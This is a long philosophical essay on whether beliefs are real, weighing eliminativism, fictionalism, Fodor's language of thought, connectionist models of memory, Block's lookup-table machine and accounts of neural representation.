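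Inferring that beliefs don't exist because a mature science has no laws about them relies on a rule that would eliminate far too much. The same rule would eliminate chairs, since no mature science is likely to have laws about them either.

A rule about meaning would better support the inference that if folk psychology is false, beliefs don't exist. Churchland holds that a theoretical term gets its meaning from the laws it appears in. If we add that a term names only things that obey most of those laws, it follows that "belief" names nothing if nothing in people obeys most of the laws of folk psychology. But his own astronomical example shows that this inference is uncertain, because a theory can be badly wrong without its being obvious which of its objects to reject. Ancient astronomers believed in stars and in a sphere that carried the stars around the earth each day. Later astronomers rejected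 the sphere but kept the stars, even though much of what the ancients believed about stars was also false.

Other philosophers think that a term such as "gold" names whatever kind of thing people were dealing with when they introduced it, however mistaken their ideas about it. If "belief" works the same way, it is very hard to show that beliefs don't exist. Witold Hensel, writing in Studia Semiotyczne, objects that a realist could abandon any supposed law about belief and still insist that the word refers. For example, if beliefs turn out not to be sentences in an inner code, the realist can say that we were wrong about what beliefs are like. The step from Stich's weaker claim to the stronger one therefore depends on a theory of reference, which neuroscientists can't supply.

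Poslajko replies to Hensel that philosophers care about beliefs because beliefs are supposed to both have content and cause behaviour. If no state does both, he argues, realism about beliefs is wrong, whatever else people decide to call "belief". This is sensible, but it makes the answer depend on what the person asking cares about. Someone who wants only to predict when the chess program will move its queen may not care about either feature.

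### Does the eliminativist believe eliminativism?

Critics have also tried to refute eliminativism without appealing to science. They argue that asserting something requires expressing a belief and intending to communicate it, so if there are no beliefs or intentions, the eliminativist's statement is meaningless noise and can't be true.

Paul Churchland replies that this objection begs the question. The critic assumes that noises mean something only if they come from beliefs and intentions, and an eliminativist will reject that theory of meaning. The supposed contradiction could just as well be a reason to give up the theory. He borrows a parody from the philosopher Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, many people thought that living things differ from dead ones by containing vital spirit. If someone denied that vital spirit exists, one of these people might answer that the speaker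 must then be dead, so his words mean nothing.

The parody shows that the charge of contradiction fails, but the two cases differ. Biologists can now say what being alive is without mentioning vital spirit, whereas nobody has yet said what asserting or arguing is without mentioning beliefs, intentions or something very like them. Churchland expects neuroscientists to replace these concepts, and in one of his stories people communicate in strings that aren't true or false. Meanwhile, he has to defend his view in a vocabulary he hopes to discard. deVries's worry about giving up persons applies here too, since Churchland needs the notion of a good argument to persuade anyone.

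### Beliefs as useful fictions

According to the editors of Studia Semiotyczne's special issue, hardly anyone still defends eliminativism in this radical form. Its main problem is that neither ordinary people nor scientists of the mind seem able to manage without belief and related concepts. Fictionalists accept this and try to keep talking about beliefs without the commitment to their existence that such talk seems to carry.

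Adam Toon defends mental fictionalism in his book *Mind as Metaphor* (2023). In *Defending mental fictionalism* (2025), he summarises it as the claim that people project the outer world of human culture, especially speech and writing, onto an inner world. On this view, the inner world doesn't exist, but people can make sense of each other by talking as if it did.

Toon's *Fictionalism and intentionality* explains how this works by changing Sellars's story about the ancestors who had no notion of inner states. In Sellars's version, a man called Jones gives them a theory of inner episodes, whereas in Toon's he gives them metaphors. Jones suggests treating people who remember things as if they carried a notebook inside them, and people who want things as if they carried a shopping list, but he warns that there are no such objects.

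Toon takes his account of metaphor from the philosopher Kendall Walton. Someone who says "George's money troubles are a heavy burden on him" pretends that George is carrying a heavy object. Under the rules of this pretence, worse troubles weigh more. The pretence is appropriate because George's account is overdrawn and he lies awake worrying about it, and the speaker is really asserting these facts. In the same way, someone who says "Tom believes that the train to Exeter departs at 12.03" pretends that Tom has an inner notebook with the time written in it. She thereby asserts facts about his behaviour, such as that he gives that time when asked and hurries to the platform at 12.02. If Tom strolled off to the waiting room instead, her assertion would be false.

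This makes Toon's denial much narrower than Churchland's. In his earlier paper *Fictionalism and the folk*, he defined fictionalism as the view that talk of mental states is useful even if there are none. He now considers it misleading to say simply that fictionalists deny mental states. He denies only that people have representations inside them. On his view, the patterns in Tom's behaviour are real, and Tom would have his beliefs even if nobody were there to describe him. So Toon's answer to whether belief is a real property of a system is closer to yes than the word "fiction" suggests.

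Toon argues that the ordinary idea of inner representations is incoherent as well as false, because sentences, maps and road signs represent things through social conventions, and nothing inside a skull is subject to conventions. He compares inner representations to the point masses of physics, which are useful although it is hard to make literal sense of a body with mass and no size. This argument applies only to the ordinary notion. Fodor never supposed that inner sentences get their meaning by convention, and Toon allows that someone may work out a technical notion that succeeds, though he doubts that it would pick out what people ordinarily call beliefs.

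Gough (2025), in *Mental fictionalism and the dangers of Cartesian apologia*, objects to Toon's claim that people can't avoid telling the story of an inner world. According to Gough, talk of the states we now count as mental is far older and more widespread than the concept of a mind. If so, Toon's analysis of particular statements also has a problem, because people without the idea of an inner world can hardly be pretending that anyone has one.

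### Can someone pretend without believing or imagining anything?

Pretending that Tom has an inner notebook apparently requires imagining one, and imagining is an intentional state. The fictionalist therefore seems to need at least one of the states she treats as fictional. Philosophers call this objection cognitive collapse. Toon thinks it is harder to answer than the charge against Churchland, because fictionalism mentions pretence in the view itself, while Churchland gets into trouble, if at all, only by asserting his view.

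Toon recognises that it isn't enough to say that imagining, like believing, exists as a pattern in behaviour. He explains talk of mental states by make-believe. If make-believe were itself a mental state, he would have to explain talk of it in the same way, which is circular. If he made an exception for make-believe, critics would ask why he doesn't make one for belief.

Toon does better by arguing that pretending is a public activity with rules, like putting on a play, rather than a mental state. At the end of a long tour, an actor may perform the part of the inspector in *An Inspector Calls* while thinking about his weekend. He no longer imagines much about the inspector, and he may even agree with the inspector's opinions, but he is still pretending to be him. The ancestors in Sellars's myth could already make assertions and ask questions before Jones came along, so Toon only has to add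 that they could also play games and tell stories.

The actor is a good example of pretending without imagining, but a weaker example of pretending without intending. A parrot that had learned the inspector's lines would not be pretending, and the natural explanation is that the actor means to play a part and the parrot doesn't. Toon would instead have to explain the difference by the actor's place in a practice.

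Toon sketches, following the philosopher John Haugeland, how such practices could arise. Creatures that tend to act alike, and that reward conformity and punish deviation, develop norms for using tools and eventually for using sounds and marks. Toon thinks simple beliefs and desires, like a dog's, require only the right behaviour, so these creatures may already have them. But he can't use thoughts that depend on language to explain what sentences mean, because he explains those thoughts partly by what people say. He concedes that he has no theory of meaning or of pretence, and concludes that fictionalism is incomplete but not incoherent. That seems fair, although a critic may reply that the missing part is the hardest. *Folk psychology as collective imagination* (2025), a commentary on Toon's book, treats imagination, like pretence, as a shared practice that can become part of people's habits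 and surroundings. If that is right, fictionalists may not need to distinguish pretending from imagining.

### Existing without being real

In *Unreal beliefs*, Poslajko (2024) holds that beliefs exist but aren't real. He counts beliefs as existing because people can truly ascribe them, but they would be real only if they formed a natural kind. The members of a natural kind must share features beyond those that define it.

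In his reply to critics in Studia Semiotyczne, Poslajko says he thinks beliefs are like valves. Valves exist, but nobody can say much about them in general beyond what the word means, whereas predators seem to share many characteristics besides hunting other animals. Knowing that a man believes the sea is cold tells us little about what he will do, except perhaps that he will say it is cold. He may refuse to bathe, or he may plunge in to show off his British fortitude. Churchland's alchemist fails this kind of test, but the test may be too strict. A body's mass doesn't tell anyone how fast it will accelerate either, unless they also know the force on it. Beliefs could similarly predict little alone but a good deal in combination with desires.

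Poslajko and Toon disagree about what people are doing when they ascribe beliefs. Toon thinks the sentence about Tom and the train isn't literally true, but that people who use it make no mistake because they are only pretending. Poslajko thinks the sentence is true, and that people go wrong when they infer from it that something inside Tom is causing him to hurry. He wants to keep Churchland's idea that people conceive of their minds in an importantly mistaken way, without concluding that they have no beliefs. Because he accepts that people believe things, he can avoid the charges of self-refutation and collapse. Toon can leave the practice of ascribing beliefs as it is, but Poslajko wants people to stop using beliefs to say what caused an action and ask only what reasons justify it.

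Tadeusz Zawidzki and Devin Sanchez Curry reply in Studia Semiotyczne that beliefs may form a natural kind of a social sort. A community could make believers predictable by expecting certain things of anyone who believes that p and holding people to those expectations. Poslajko concedes that he can't rule this out, but he thinks non-realism is the default until realists produce surprising generalisations about beliefs.

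In the same issue, Piotr Kozak argues that norms of reasoning can change how people reason only if their beliefs are causes. Poslajko responds by denying that anyone adopts such norms intentionally. He says other people's criticism improves our reasoning without any intention on our part. He admits that this may be a serious drawback of his view. The denial also fits badly with his proposal to revise the concept of belief, since he presumably hopes readers will adopt the proposal because they accept his reasons.

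Toon and Poslajko would probably also judge the chess program differently. Toon thinks that metaphors can be more or less apt, and that it can help to treat a dog as if it had its address written down inside. He could say the same of the designer's remark about the queen. But when Schwitzgebel asked Poslajko whether his view would allow robots to have beliefs, Poslajko answered that a system needs a rich web of dispositions, including motives and plans of its own, which a program that only plays chess doesn't have.

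## Must a belief be a distinct state inside the system?

Toon and Poslajko both deny that something inside Tom that carries his train's departure time makes him hurry to the platform. Fodor, an inner-state realist, thought that something does, so he would reject premise 1 of the argument from omission.

### Fodor's language of thought

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives a simple case. Mary walks to the refrigerator because she believes there is orange juice in it and wants to drink some. On Fodor's theory, roughly the following happens:

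1. Mary has a symbol in her brain that means that there is orange juice in the refrigerator, and another that means that she drinks orange juice. Her brain uses one in the way that makes it a belief and the other in the way that makes it a desire.
2. The symbols have parts, as sentences have words. A part that means orange juice occurs in both.
3. Processes in her brain respond only to the form of the symbols. They can match the shared part, much as a computer finds a word in a document without knowing what it means, and the match helps to produce a plan.
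4. What these processes do with the form of the symbols makes sense in the light of their content, so Mary goes to the refrigerator and not to the garage.

The match between form and content is easiest to see in logic. Suppose a machine adds the string Q to its store whenever it finds both P and "if P then Q". It checks only the shapes of the strings, but if P and "if P then Q" are true, so is Q. The mechanical process has done what a careful reasoner would do. In *Does Semantics Run the Psyche*, a discussion of Fodor's book *Psychosemantics*, the philosopher Radu Bogdan sums up the idea by saying that attitudes cause things "in virtue of their semantically sensitive syntax".

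None of this explains why a given symbol means orange juice. Fodor thought he needed a further theory to explain that, in terms a natural scientist could accept. He also thought a great deal depended on this theory. Stich quotes him as saying that the collapse of commonsense psychology would be "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species".

One of Fodor's arguments starts from how well folk psychology works. In *Psychosemantics* he imagines a stranger who telephones from Arizona to ask whether he would like to lecture there next Tuesday. He says yes, and that he will be on the three o'clock flight. The stranger can now predict where Fodor's body will be several days later, using only what his words mean. Fodor thinks the best explanation of her success is that his words express states with the content she attributes to them, and that these states later cause him to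 board the plane.

That is a reasonable argument for some inner organisation that follows content. It is a weaker argument for one symbol per belief, because the stranger would be just as successful if Fodor's brain stored his plans in some other way that led to the same flight. Dennett thinks he can explain the stranger's success without inner sentences.

Fodor's other argument concerns the structure of thought. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". *Some Remarks on Jerry Fodor's Arguments for a Language of Thought* reconstructs his step from this fact about language to a claim about thought. Understanding a sentence means grasping the thought it standardly conveys, so anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This is called the systematicity of thought. We would expect it if both thoughts consist of the same parts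 in a different order. If thoughts had no parts, a person might be able to have one and not the other, just as a tourist who has memorized a sentence from a phrase book may be unable to rearrange its words to say something else.

Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used systematicity to argue against neural networks as theories of the mind. *Systematicity redux* sets out the dilemma they posed. If a network can't explain systematicity, it is an inadequate theory of the mind. If it explains systematicity by having sentence-like symbols, it is only a way of building what Fodor had already described. Critics have tried to find a network that explains systematicity without such symbols.

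Even if Fodor and Pylyshyn are right, systematicity concerns the thoughts a person can have, and at any moment a person is not thinking about most of their beliefs. When the question of orange juice came up, Mary could form a sentence-like thought from a memory that contained no separate item for it. Fodor's own claim is about the states that take part in a train of thought, and he did not require a symbol in every case. He allowed that a program might follow a rule such as "get the queen out early" without representing it, so long as it represented the positions that the rule applies to.

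### Sixteen facts about dogs, cats and fish

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argue that ordinary people share Fodor's assumption about separate states, and that the assumption might be false. They call it propositional modularity, the view that beliefs and desires are functionally discrete states that have content and cause behaviour and other beliefs.

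Their evidence that people assume this comes from things it makes sense to say. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and she believes she can do either at her office. When she goes there, people accept that it may have been only one of these desires that moved her, even though the other would have been enough. Similarly, Inspector Clouseau may infer that the butler is lying from what he knows about the village hotel, the morning train, or both.

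Many older models of memory represent each belief as a distinct state. In a semantic network, for example, each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts involved, so a modeller can delete one proposition without changing the others.

Ramsey and colleagues built a different sort of model, Network A, with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, as is usual in such networks, its whole memory consists of 68 connection strengths and five biases (a bias is a number that a unit adds to what it receives). They coded each sentence as 16 binary digits, eight for the animal and eight for the property, so "Dogs have fur" became 11000011 00001111. Ten of the 16 sentences were true and six, such as "Fish have fleas", were false. They trained the network by backpropagation, which repeatedly adjusts the strengths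 and biases to reduce the error in the output, until it gave more than 0.9 for every true sentence and less than 0.1 for every false one.

Network A now classified the sixteen sentences correctly as true or false, but Ramsey and colleagues could find no part of it that stored "Dogs have fur". Each answer depended on many of the connection strengths and biases, and each strength contributed to many answers. They concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network used one stored proposition rather than another on a given occasion. Then they trained Network B on the same sixteen sentences plus "Fish have eggs". It differed from A in many places, none of them recognisable as the extra fact.

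They add a point that Fodor suggested to them. Indefinitely many networks could store the information that dogs have fur, and described by their connection strengths, these networks would have nothing in common that a scientist could base laws on. Folk psychology treats everyone who believes that dogs have fur as alike in a way that supports predictions, while a connectionist psychologist would regard the same people as a group with no such similarity.

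Ramsey and colleagues conclude only that if networks of this kind give the best account of human memory, there are no beliefs, just as there is no phlogiston. The networks must also be theories of memory itself. If they only showed how neurons carry out the operations of a system with separate beliefs, they would not be evidence against such a system. Ramsey and colleagues do not claim that human memory is like this, and they expect that Fodor would happily argue in reverse, that such networks should be rejected because there are beliefs.

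### Did the network have sixteen things to store?

Because the argument is conditional, it doesn't depend on the networks being more than toys. The example is still weaker than it looks. In the published codes, the code for every property that Ramsey and colleagues give to dogs and cats (fur, paws, fleas and legs) contains at least four 1s, while the code for each of the three fish properties in the original list contains exactly two. A network could therefore get all sixteen answers right with a single rule that accepts properties with few 1s for fish and properties with many 1s for anything else.

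Ramsey and colleagues report that Network A also answered correctly about two sentences outside its training set, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales". The same rule gives both answers, though the network may not have learned that rule. If it did, we shouldn't expect to find sixteen separate items inside the network, because it could answer correctly without storing sixteen separate facts. Similarly, a person who worked out from a general rule that cats have legs wouldn't need a separate record of that fact.

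The comparison with Network B has a similar weakness. Ramsey and colleagues trained Network B separately on the longer list, and separate training can produce widespread differences that are unrelated to the added proposition. To show what happens when a believer learns one more thing, they would have had to teach "Fish have eggs" to Network A and see what changed.

Ramsey and colleagues consider whether separate beliefs might be present in a form that is hard to see. A word processor may scatter the pieces of a sentence across a computer's memory. Someone inspecting the memory would struggle to find the sentence, but a person who knew the system could still erase it without erasing any other. Ramsey and colleagues concede that their networks might contain some hidden code like this, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. But they think their critics must show that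 such a code is likely, which was a fair position when nobody had looked very hard for one.

Some critics proposed that a belief might be a pattern of activity in the hidden units. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and the belief would be the point these values mark in a four-dimensional space. Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last. A reader who has known for years that kangaroos are marsupials has probably not thought about it today, but a network has only one pattern of activity at a time. The hidden units also take on a pattern when the network receives "Fish have fleas", which it classifies as false. Such a pattern could at most represent which sentence the network is processing, before the network classifies it as true or false.

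Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested that a belief could be something more lasting, the disposition to produce a certain pattern on receiving a certain sentence. A sugar cube is soluble even while it is dry, and Network A could likewise have its disposition about dogs while it is processing a sentence about fish. Ramsey and colleagues accept that such dispositions last, but they don't see how one could be active while another was idle, since the same connections in Network A underlie them all. Clouseau's belief about the train, by contrast, can have an effect on a day when his belief about the hotel has none.

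This reply is convincing about Network A, but it is less clear what it shows about Clouseau. Network A takes in one sentence and gives one verdict. It never draws a conclusion from two things it has already accepted, so it isn't surprising that nobody can say which of its beliefs it reasoned from.

Like Kalis, Bogdan doubts that people assume separate inner states. He regards folk psychology as a practice of getting and sharing information about other people, which evolved for social purposes and requires no particular design of the mind. In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, the philosopher Frances Egan adds that folk psychology needn't be false just because connectionists fail to vindicate it.

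The remark about Alice is still hard to explain on these views. If people say that she went to see her assistant, and add that she would have gone anyway to send her e-mail, they seem to be saying which of two states caused her to go, and not only what she would do in various circumstances. Perhaps people only half mean this, or are often wrong when they say it. But Ramsey and colleagues have found a case where ordinary talk appears to require separate inner causes, though it is narrower than belief in general.

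### A machine that looks up its answers

Even if beliefs don't have to be separate items inside a system, its internal workings may still matter to whether it has beliefs. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine intended to refute the view that a system has beliefs if it behaves as a believer would. Block says the machine lacks "intelligence", by which he means thought or reason, so his argument applies to belief if having beliefs requires some capacity to think.

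The machine takes part in a Turing test, a typed conversation in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person. If the test lasts an hour, the number of strings of sentences that anyone could type is enormous but finite. A huge team of programmers picks out every string in which one party's remarks are sensible throughout. For those remarks, they might use whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, chooses one at random, and types its next sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, and so on.

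The machine would respond sensibly to anything, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both by copying each one's moves against the other.

Someone might understandably deny that the machine has beliefs. Suppose it types that Bertha's husband is bald, and an hour's worth of other conversations contain jokes about his head, advice on hats and a refusal to buy him a comb. Bertha would say all of these things because of one belief, but the machine stores them as separate entries, so changing one would leave the rest the same. Beliefs combine with other beliefs and with desires to produce many different kinds of behaviour, and nothing in the machine does this.

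This makes the machine hard to use in support of Fodor. Its entries are discrete, and an engineer could delete them one at a time. Network A has no discrete entries, but it can use what it has learned about dogs when it deals with cats. So the machine's problem is not a lack of separate states. Block requires much less than Fodor does. He imagines Martians who behave like people but process information quite differently, and says it would be chauvinism to deny that they think. He claims only that at least one way of producing intelligent behaviour doesn't count as thinking.

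### Could anyone build it?

Block himself raises the objection that his machine would need an absurd amount of memory. He roughly estimates that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words. An hour's test might use a hundred of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, gets a far larger number, with more than 17,000 digits.

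Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, works out how long such a machine could last. He takes speech to carry about 16.7 bits a second (200 words a minute at five bits a word). The number of possible conversations then doubles every 0.06 seconds, and the machine needs at least one bit of storage for each. If αr³ is the number of bits that fit in a sphere of radius r, and β is the rate of speech in bits per second, the longest conversation it can manage is

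t = log₂(αr³) / β

Shieber allows one bit for every Planck volume, about 10¹⁰⁵ of which fit in a cubic metre. A memory the size of the universe at that density could store enough answers for 37 seconds of conversation, but signals would take billions of years to cross it. Once he requires the answers to arrive in time, the limit falls to about 27 seconds. At a more realistic density of a terabit per cubic centimetre, a machine with a radius of one mile could store enough for less than six seconds.

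Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. Someone who amends the claim to say that intelligence is sensible conversation produced without exponential growth in memory has added a condition about what goes on inside the system, which is what Block wanted them to admit.

Block and Shieber are both right because they answer different questions. Block shows that behaving like a believer isn't the same as being one. Shieber shows that such behaviour is still good evidence of belief, because anything in the actual world that keeps up a sensible conversation for several minutes can't be doing it by looking up whole conversations. It must be organised so that the same resources serve many different replies.

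Two philosophers question Block's argument that the machine lacks intelligence. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami argues that its linguistic behaviour shows what it lacks, and that its inner processes are irrelevant. McDermott doubts that it obviously lacks anything. If scientists could write a program that models a human mind, an automatic procedure could turn that program into an equivalent table, with no programmers thinking up replies. He thinks anyone who credits the original program with mental states should also credit this optimised version with them. This is hard to accept for a table that covers every conversation in advance. A printed table of square roots gives the same answers as the calculation that produced it, but no calculation takes place when someone looks up a root. McDermott does show, though, that "the programmers did the thinking" can't be the whole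 explanation.

### Belief as a set of dispositions

Eric Schwitzgebel holds that to believe something is roughly to have the dispositions that people associate with believing it. Someone who believes that it is raining will tend to take an umbrella, say "yes" if a friend asks, feel surprised if the street turns out to be dry, and conclude that the washing is getting wet. These include dispositions to feel and think as well as to act, so his account differs from the view that belief is only behaviour. He also rejects Fodor's view that beliefs involve inner sentences.

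Gilbert Ryle defended a dispositional view in 1949, and Block reviews the objections that most philosophers came to regard as decisive against such views. The first is that what people do depends on their other mental states. A man who wants an ice cream will not take one if he thinks it is axle grease. The second is that a perfect actor could show every outward sign of a mental state without being in it. Schwitzgebel can answer both. To the first, he says that each disposition holds only when other things are equal, and he freely mentions other mental states to say when they are not equal. To the second, he can reply that the actor has the wrong private thoughts and feelings. As a result, his account can't be used to define belief in terms that don't already refer to minds.

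The account's main advantage is in cases where people have some of the dispositions but not others. Schwitzgebel describes Juliet, a professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely maintains that all races are equally intelligent. Yet she is surprised when a black student says something clever, and expects less of the black students in her class before they have spoken. He also describes Ben, who has read that a bridge on his way to work is closed for a month, but drives towards it the next morning anyway. Schwitzgebel thinks Juliet is somewhere between believing and not believing that the races are equally intelligent, and Ben is in the same position about the bridge being closed. On his view, once someone has described what Juliet says, feels, expects and does, there is no further fact about what she really believes, just as there may be none about whether a man who is lively with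 friends and silent at work is really an extravert.

An inner-state realist would expect a definite answer, since the symbol is either in place or not. This seems the better account of Ben, who has stored the information but failed to retrieve it this morning. Ramsey and colleagues similarly point out that a person can believe for a long time that the keys are in the refrigerator and still go on searching the bedroom. Juliet's case is harder for the realist, who can say either that she believes in equality but has some bad habits, or that she has two contradictory symbols. Her behaviour fits both accounts, so the realist would need other evidence to choose between them.

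Critics also complain that dispositions explain nothing. To say that Mary went to the refrigerator because she was disposed to go there if she wanted juice sounds empty. But saying she had a whole cluster of dispositions is informative, because someone who sees her walk to the refrigerator can then also predict what she will say when her brother asks for juice. Something in her brain must produce these dispositions. Schwitzgebel leaves open whether one state produces all of them or many states produce a few each.

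### Which senses of "real" require a separate state

If "real" means present as a distinct part, then a belief needs a distinct state, and Network A has no real beliefs. The other senses are less demanding. Mary's dispositions don't depend on whether anyone is watching her, so a belief that consists of them is independent of observers in the sense that matters most. People do decide which dispositions to group under one name, but that doesn't change the dispositions, just as deciding how high a hill must be to count as a mountain doesn't change the height of the ground.

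Explanations by belief generally don't need separate states either. The stranger in Arizona can explain why Fodor arrived on Tuesday without any view about how his brain stores appointments. Her explanation requires only that something in him keeps his plans coherent enough to support all the predictions she might make, and Block's machine doesn't meet even that requirement.

Causal claims are the difficult case. Mary's belief may count as a cause simply because she would have stayed in her chair without it, and that could be true even if her memory were like Network A's. That test doesn't work for Alice, because she would have gone to her office with only one of her two desires. The claim that she went because of the assistant, and that the e-mail played no part, requires two states that can act separately. If there are no such states in Alice's head, the claim isn't true, although she would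 still have wanted to do both things.

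## Whether the sciences of mechanism do leave content out

Fodor rejected premise 1 of the argument from omission because he expected scientists to find sentence-like symbols in the brain. The premise may be false for a simpler reason. Neuroscientists already use content to describe mechanisms when they say that certain cells in a rat's brain represent places, or that cells in the visual system represent edges. If these statements are part of the explanation, a complete mechanistic account mentions content as well as parts, activities and organisation. If they are only commentary on it, premise 1 may still be true.

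### How the brain holds the eyes still

When someone's eyes jump to a new position, elastic tissue pulls them back towards the centre. The nerve signal that moves them is a brief burst, so the muscles need another signal to hold the eyes in place once it ends. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung modelled a network in the brainstem that could supply one. Its neurons excite each other, which keeps their activity going after the burst has stopped. A simplified version of the idea fits into one equation:

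τ dr/dt = −r + wr + b

Here r is the activity of the network, measured from the level at which the eye points straight ahead, and b is the incoming burst. w is the strength with which the neurons excite each other, and τ is the time over which their activity would fade without that excitation, say a tenth of a second. If w is exactly 1, the excitation cancels out the fading, so the burst pushes r to a new level and both r and the eye stay where the burst put them. If w is less than 1, r fades with a time constant of τ/(1 − w). With w at 0.99, this is ten seconds, and in the first second an eye turned 20 degrees to the right drifts back to about 18 degrees, compared with about 7 degrees if w is 0.9.

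So far, this account describes only parts and what they do, yet it predicts where the eye will go. A neuroscientist would normally add that the burst represents the eye's velocity, that r represents its position, and that the network computes position by adding up velocity over time.

The second description lets us distinguish success from error, whereas in the equation 1 and 0.9 are only two values of w. What counts as an error depends on what r represents. When w is 0.9, the eye drifts back as r fades, so r stays accurate if it represents the eye's current position, but becomes inaccurate as soon as the drift begins if it is a memory of the position that the burst called for. If w is 1 but the muscles don't work, the activity stays at the level for 20 degrees while the eye stays at the centre, so r misrepresents the current position but is still an accurate memory. Morgan and Piccinini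 (2017), in *Towards a Cognitive Neuroscience of Intentionality*, describe the network's state as a memory of eye position that stabilises the gaze, which fits best with treating drift as the error.

The second description also helps to explain why the network suits an animal with eyes. An animal sees a stationary object clearly when its eye is still, because the image stays in one place on the retina. Adding up velocities is useful because the total corresponds to a position the eye needs to hold. But we could say this without the word "represents", by saying that the network's activity varies with the position of the eye and that animals see better when their eyes are steady. The second description therefore adds a relation between the network and something outside it, and a standard for when the network is right. Philosophers disagree about whether the system itself has these or whether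 they come from the person describing it.

### Egan's intentional gloss

In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan (2018) would treat the statement about eye position as an "intentional gloss", a commentary on what the network's states represent in the animal's surroundings. The theory proper, as she calls it, specifies a mathematical function, which for this network is integration, and the states and processes that compute it. It also includes what those states normally vary with, such as the direction of the eye. She thinks this is enough to explain why an animal succeeds at a task and why it sometimes fails.

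Egan's main argument is that nothing in nature settles precisely enough what a state represents. A frog has an internal state that makes it flick out its tongue when a fly passes. Philosophers have variously held that the state represents a fly, frog food, or a small dark moving thing, and different tongue-flicks would be mistakes on each view. Egan thinks the choice depends on what someone wants to explain. A scientist studying the frog's place in its environment will probably say "fly", while one studying how its eyes work may prefer "small dark moving thing".

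Egan doesn't think the states themselves depend on anyone's interests. She compares them to genes, which are real even though biologists identify them by what they do and ignore much of their chemistry. The gloss connects the mathematics to the ability that people wanted to understand, which helps bridge the gap between Sellars's two images. It can also guide research. A vision scientist may say that some structure represents edges before anyone knows what the structure is or how it works.

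The philosopher William Bechtel objects that this misdescribes neuroscience. In the 1970s, researchers discovered place cells, which are cells in a rat's hippocampus that fire when the animal is in a particular location. The discovery led others to look for more cells that help rats find their way, and they found some that respond to head direction and some that respond to boundaries. Bechtel says the goal of such research is to find out what content the representations have. Egan replies that the real achievement is finding out what makes a cell fire and how its firing affects behaviour. Once scientists know that, she says, the word "represents" adds nothing of theoretical importance.

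Egan seems right that one could rewrite the findings this way, but her view supports premise 1 less than it first appears. She counts one kind of content as part of the theory proper. When she says that a mechanism computes a function, she means that its inputs represent the numbers that go into the function and its outputs represent the results. So even her austere theory describes some states as being about numbers, though not about flies. The theory proper also includes the relations between these states and the animal's surroundings. If a state's content consists of such relations, Egan's theory includes that content without calling it content.

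### Shea on content and success

Nicholas Shea thinks that content consists of relations between a system's internal states and the world. In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), he starts from task functions, his term for outcomes that a system produces reliably in a range of circumstances, and that natural selection, learning or the organism's own survival has helped to stabilise. The system produces these outcomes by using such a relation, for example a correlation or a similarity in structure. A state represents the condition whose relation to it most directly explains how the system performs its task.

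This gives the eye network a standard of error that doesn't depend on what anyone wants to explain. The network holds the gaze steady from many starting positions, and animals have presumably kept such networks because steady eyes are useful, so drift is a failure at the network's own task. Shea's account also narrows down what the frog could be representing. The correlation with small dark things explains how the frog feeds only because most small dark things near it are food, so the correlation with food explains it more directly. It is less clear that we could use the account to choose between food and flies.

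The most serious objection is that the word "content" adds nothing to the explanation. Once scientists have described the mechanism, the correlations and the history, they have explained everything that Shea wants content to explain. If an exact copy of the eye network had come together by chance a moment ago, it would hold an eye just as steady, but it would have no history of doing so and, on Shea's account, no content yet. So it seems that the original network's content can't be what holds its eye still. This resembles the causal exclusion argument, which says that if a physical cause is sufficient for an effect, a mental cause contributes nothing to it.

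Shea can answer that content is meant to explain why the system keeps succeeding at something that matters to it, and the copy hasn't yet succeeded at anything. He can also answer that a property isn't idle just because someone can list the facts it consists of, as the formula for temperature suggests. I think the second answer is good if the facts Shea mentions determine what a state represents. If they allow several interpretations, as Egan expects, scientists who choose one are adding something those facts don't contain.

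### A map in the hippocampus and a clock in a leaf

Morgan and Piccinini think that a gloss can't do what people wanted content for. If brain states have content only because scientists interpret them, finding such states doesn't help to explain how a person can think about Paris. They argue that cognitive neuroscience can explain this, starting with an account of representation from the psychologist Randy Gallistel. On his account, one structure represents another if it meets these conditions:

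- The relations within the first structure match the relations within the second.
- Information flows from the second to the first, which keeps them matched.
- The system deals successfully with the second structure by making use of the first.

The eye network qualifies because its levels of activity are ordered in the same way as the eye's positions, signals about eye movements keep the activity matched to the eye's position, and the brain uses the activity to steady the gaze.

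William Ramsey, who helped build Network A, doubts that most of what neuroscientists call representations really are representations. He thinks an edge detector or a place cell merely responds to something, like the sensor in an automatic tap, whereas a map stands in for a city. Morgan and Piccinini answer that place cells work together. In a 1997 model by Alexei Samsonovich and Bruce McNaughton, signals about how far and in what direction a rat has moved push a "bump" of activity across a network of place cells, so that the bump tracks the rat's location. Morgan and Piccinini say that describing this network without treating it as a map wouldn't show how it helps the rat navigate.

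Egan could describe the bump, the rat's movements and the match between them without calling anything a map. Her stronger objection is that any set of states resembles many things in structure. Gallistel's other conditions exclude most of these things, but perhaps not all. For example, they exclude a city the rat has never visited, because no information from it reaches the rat's brain.

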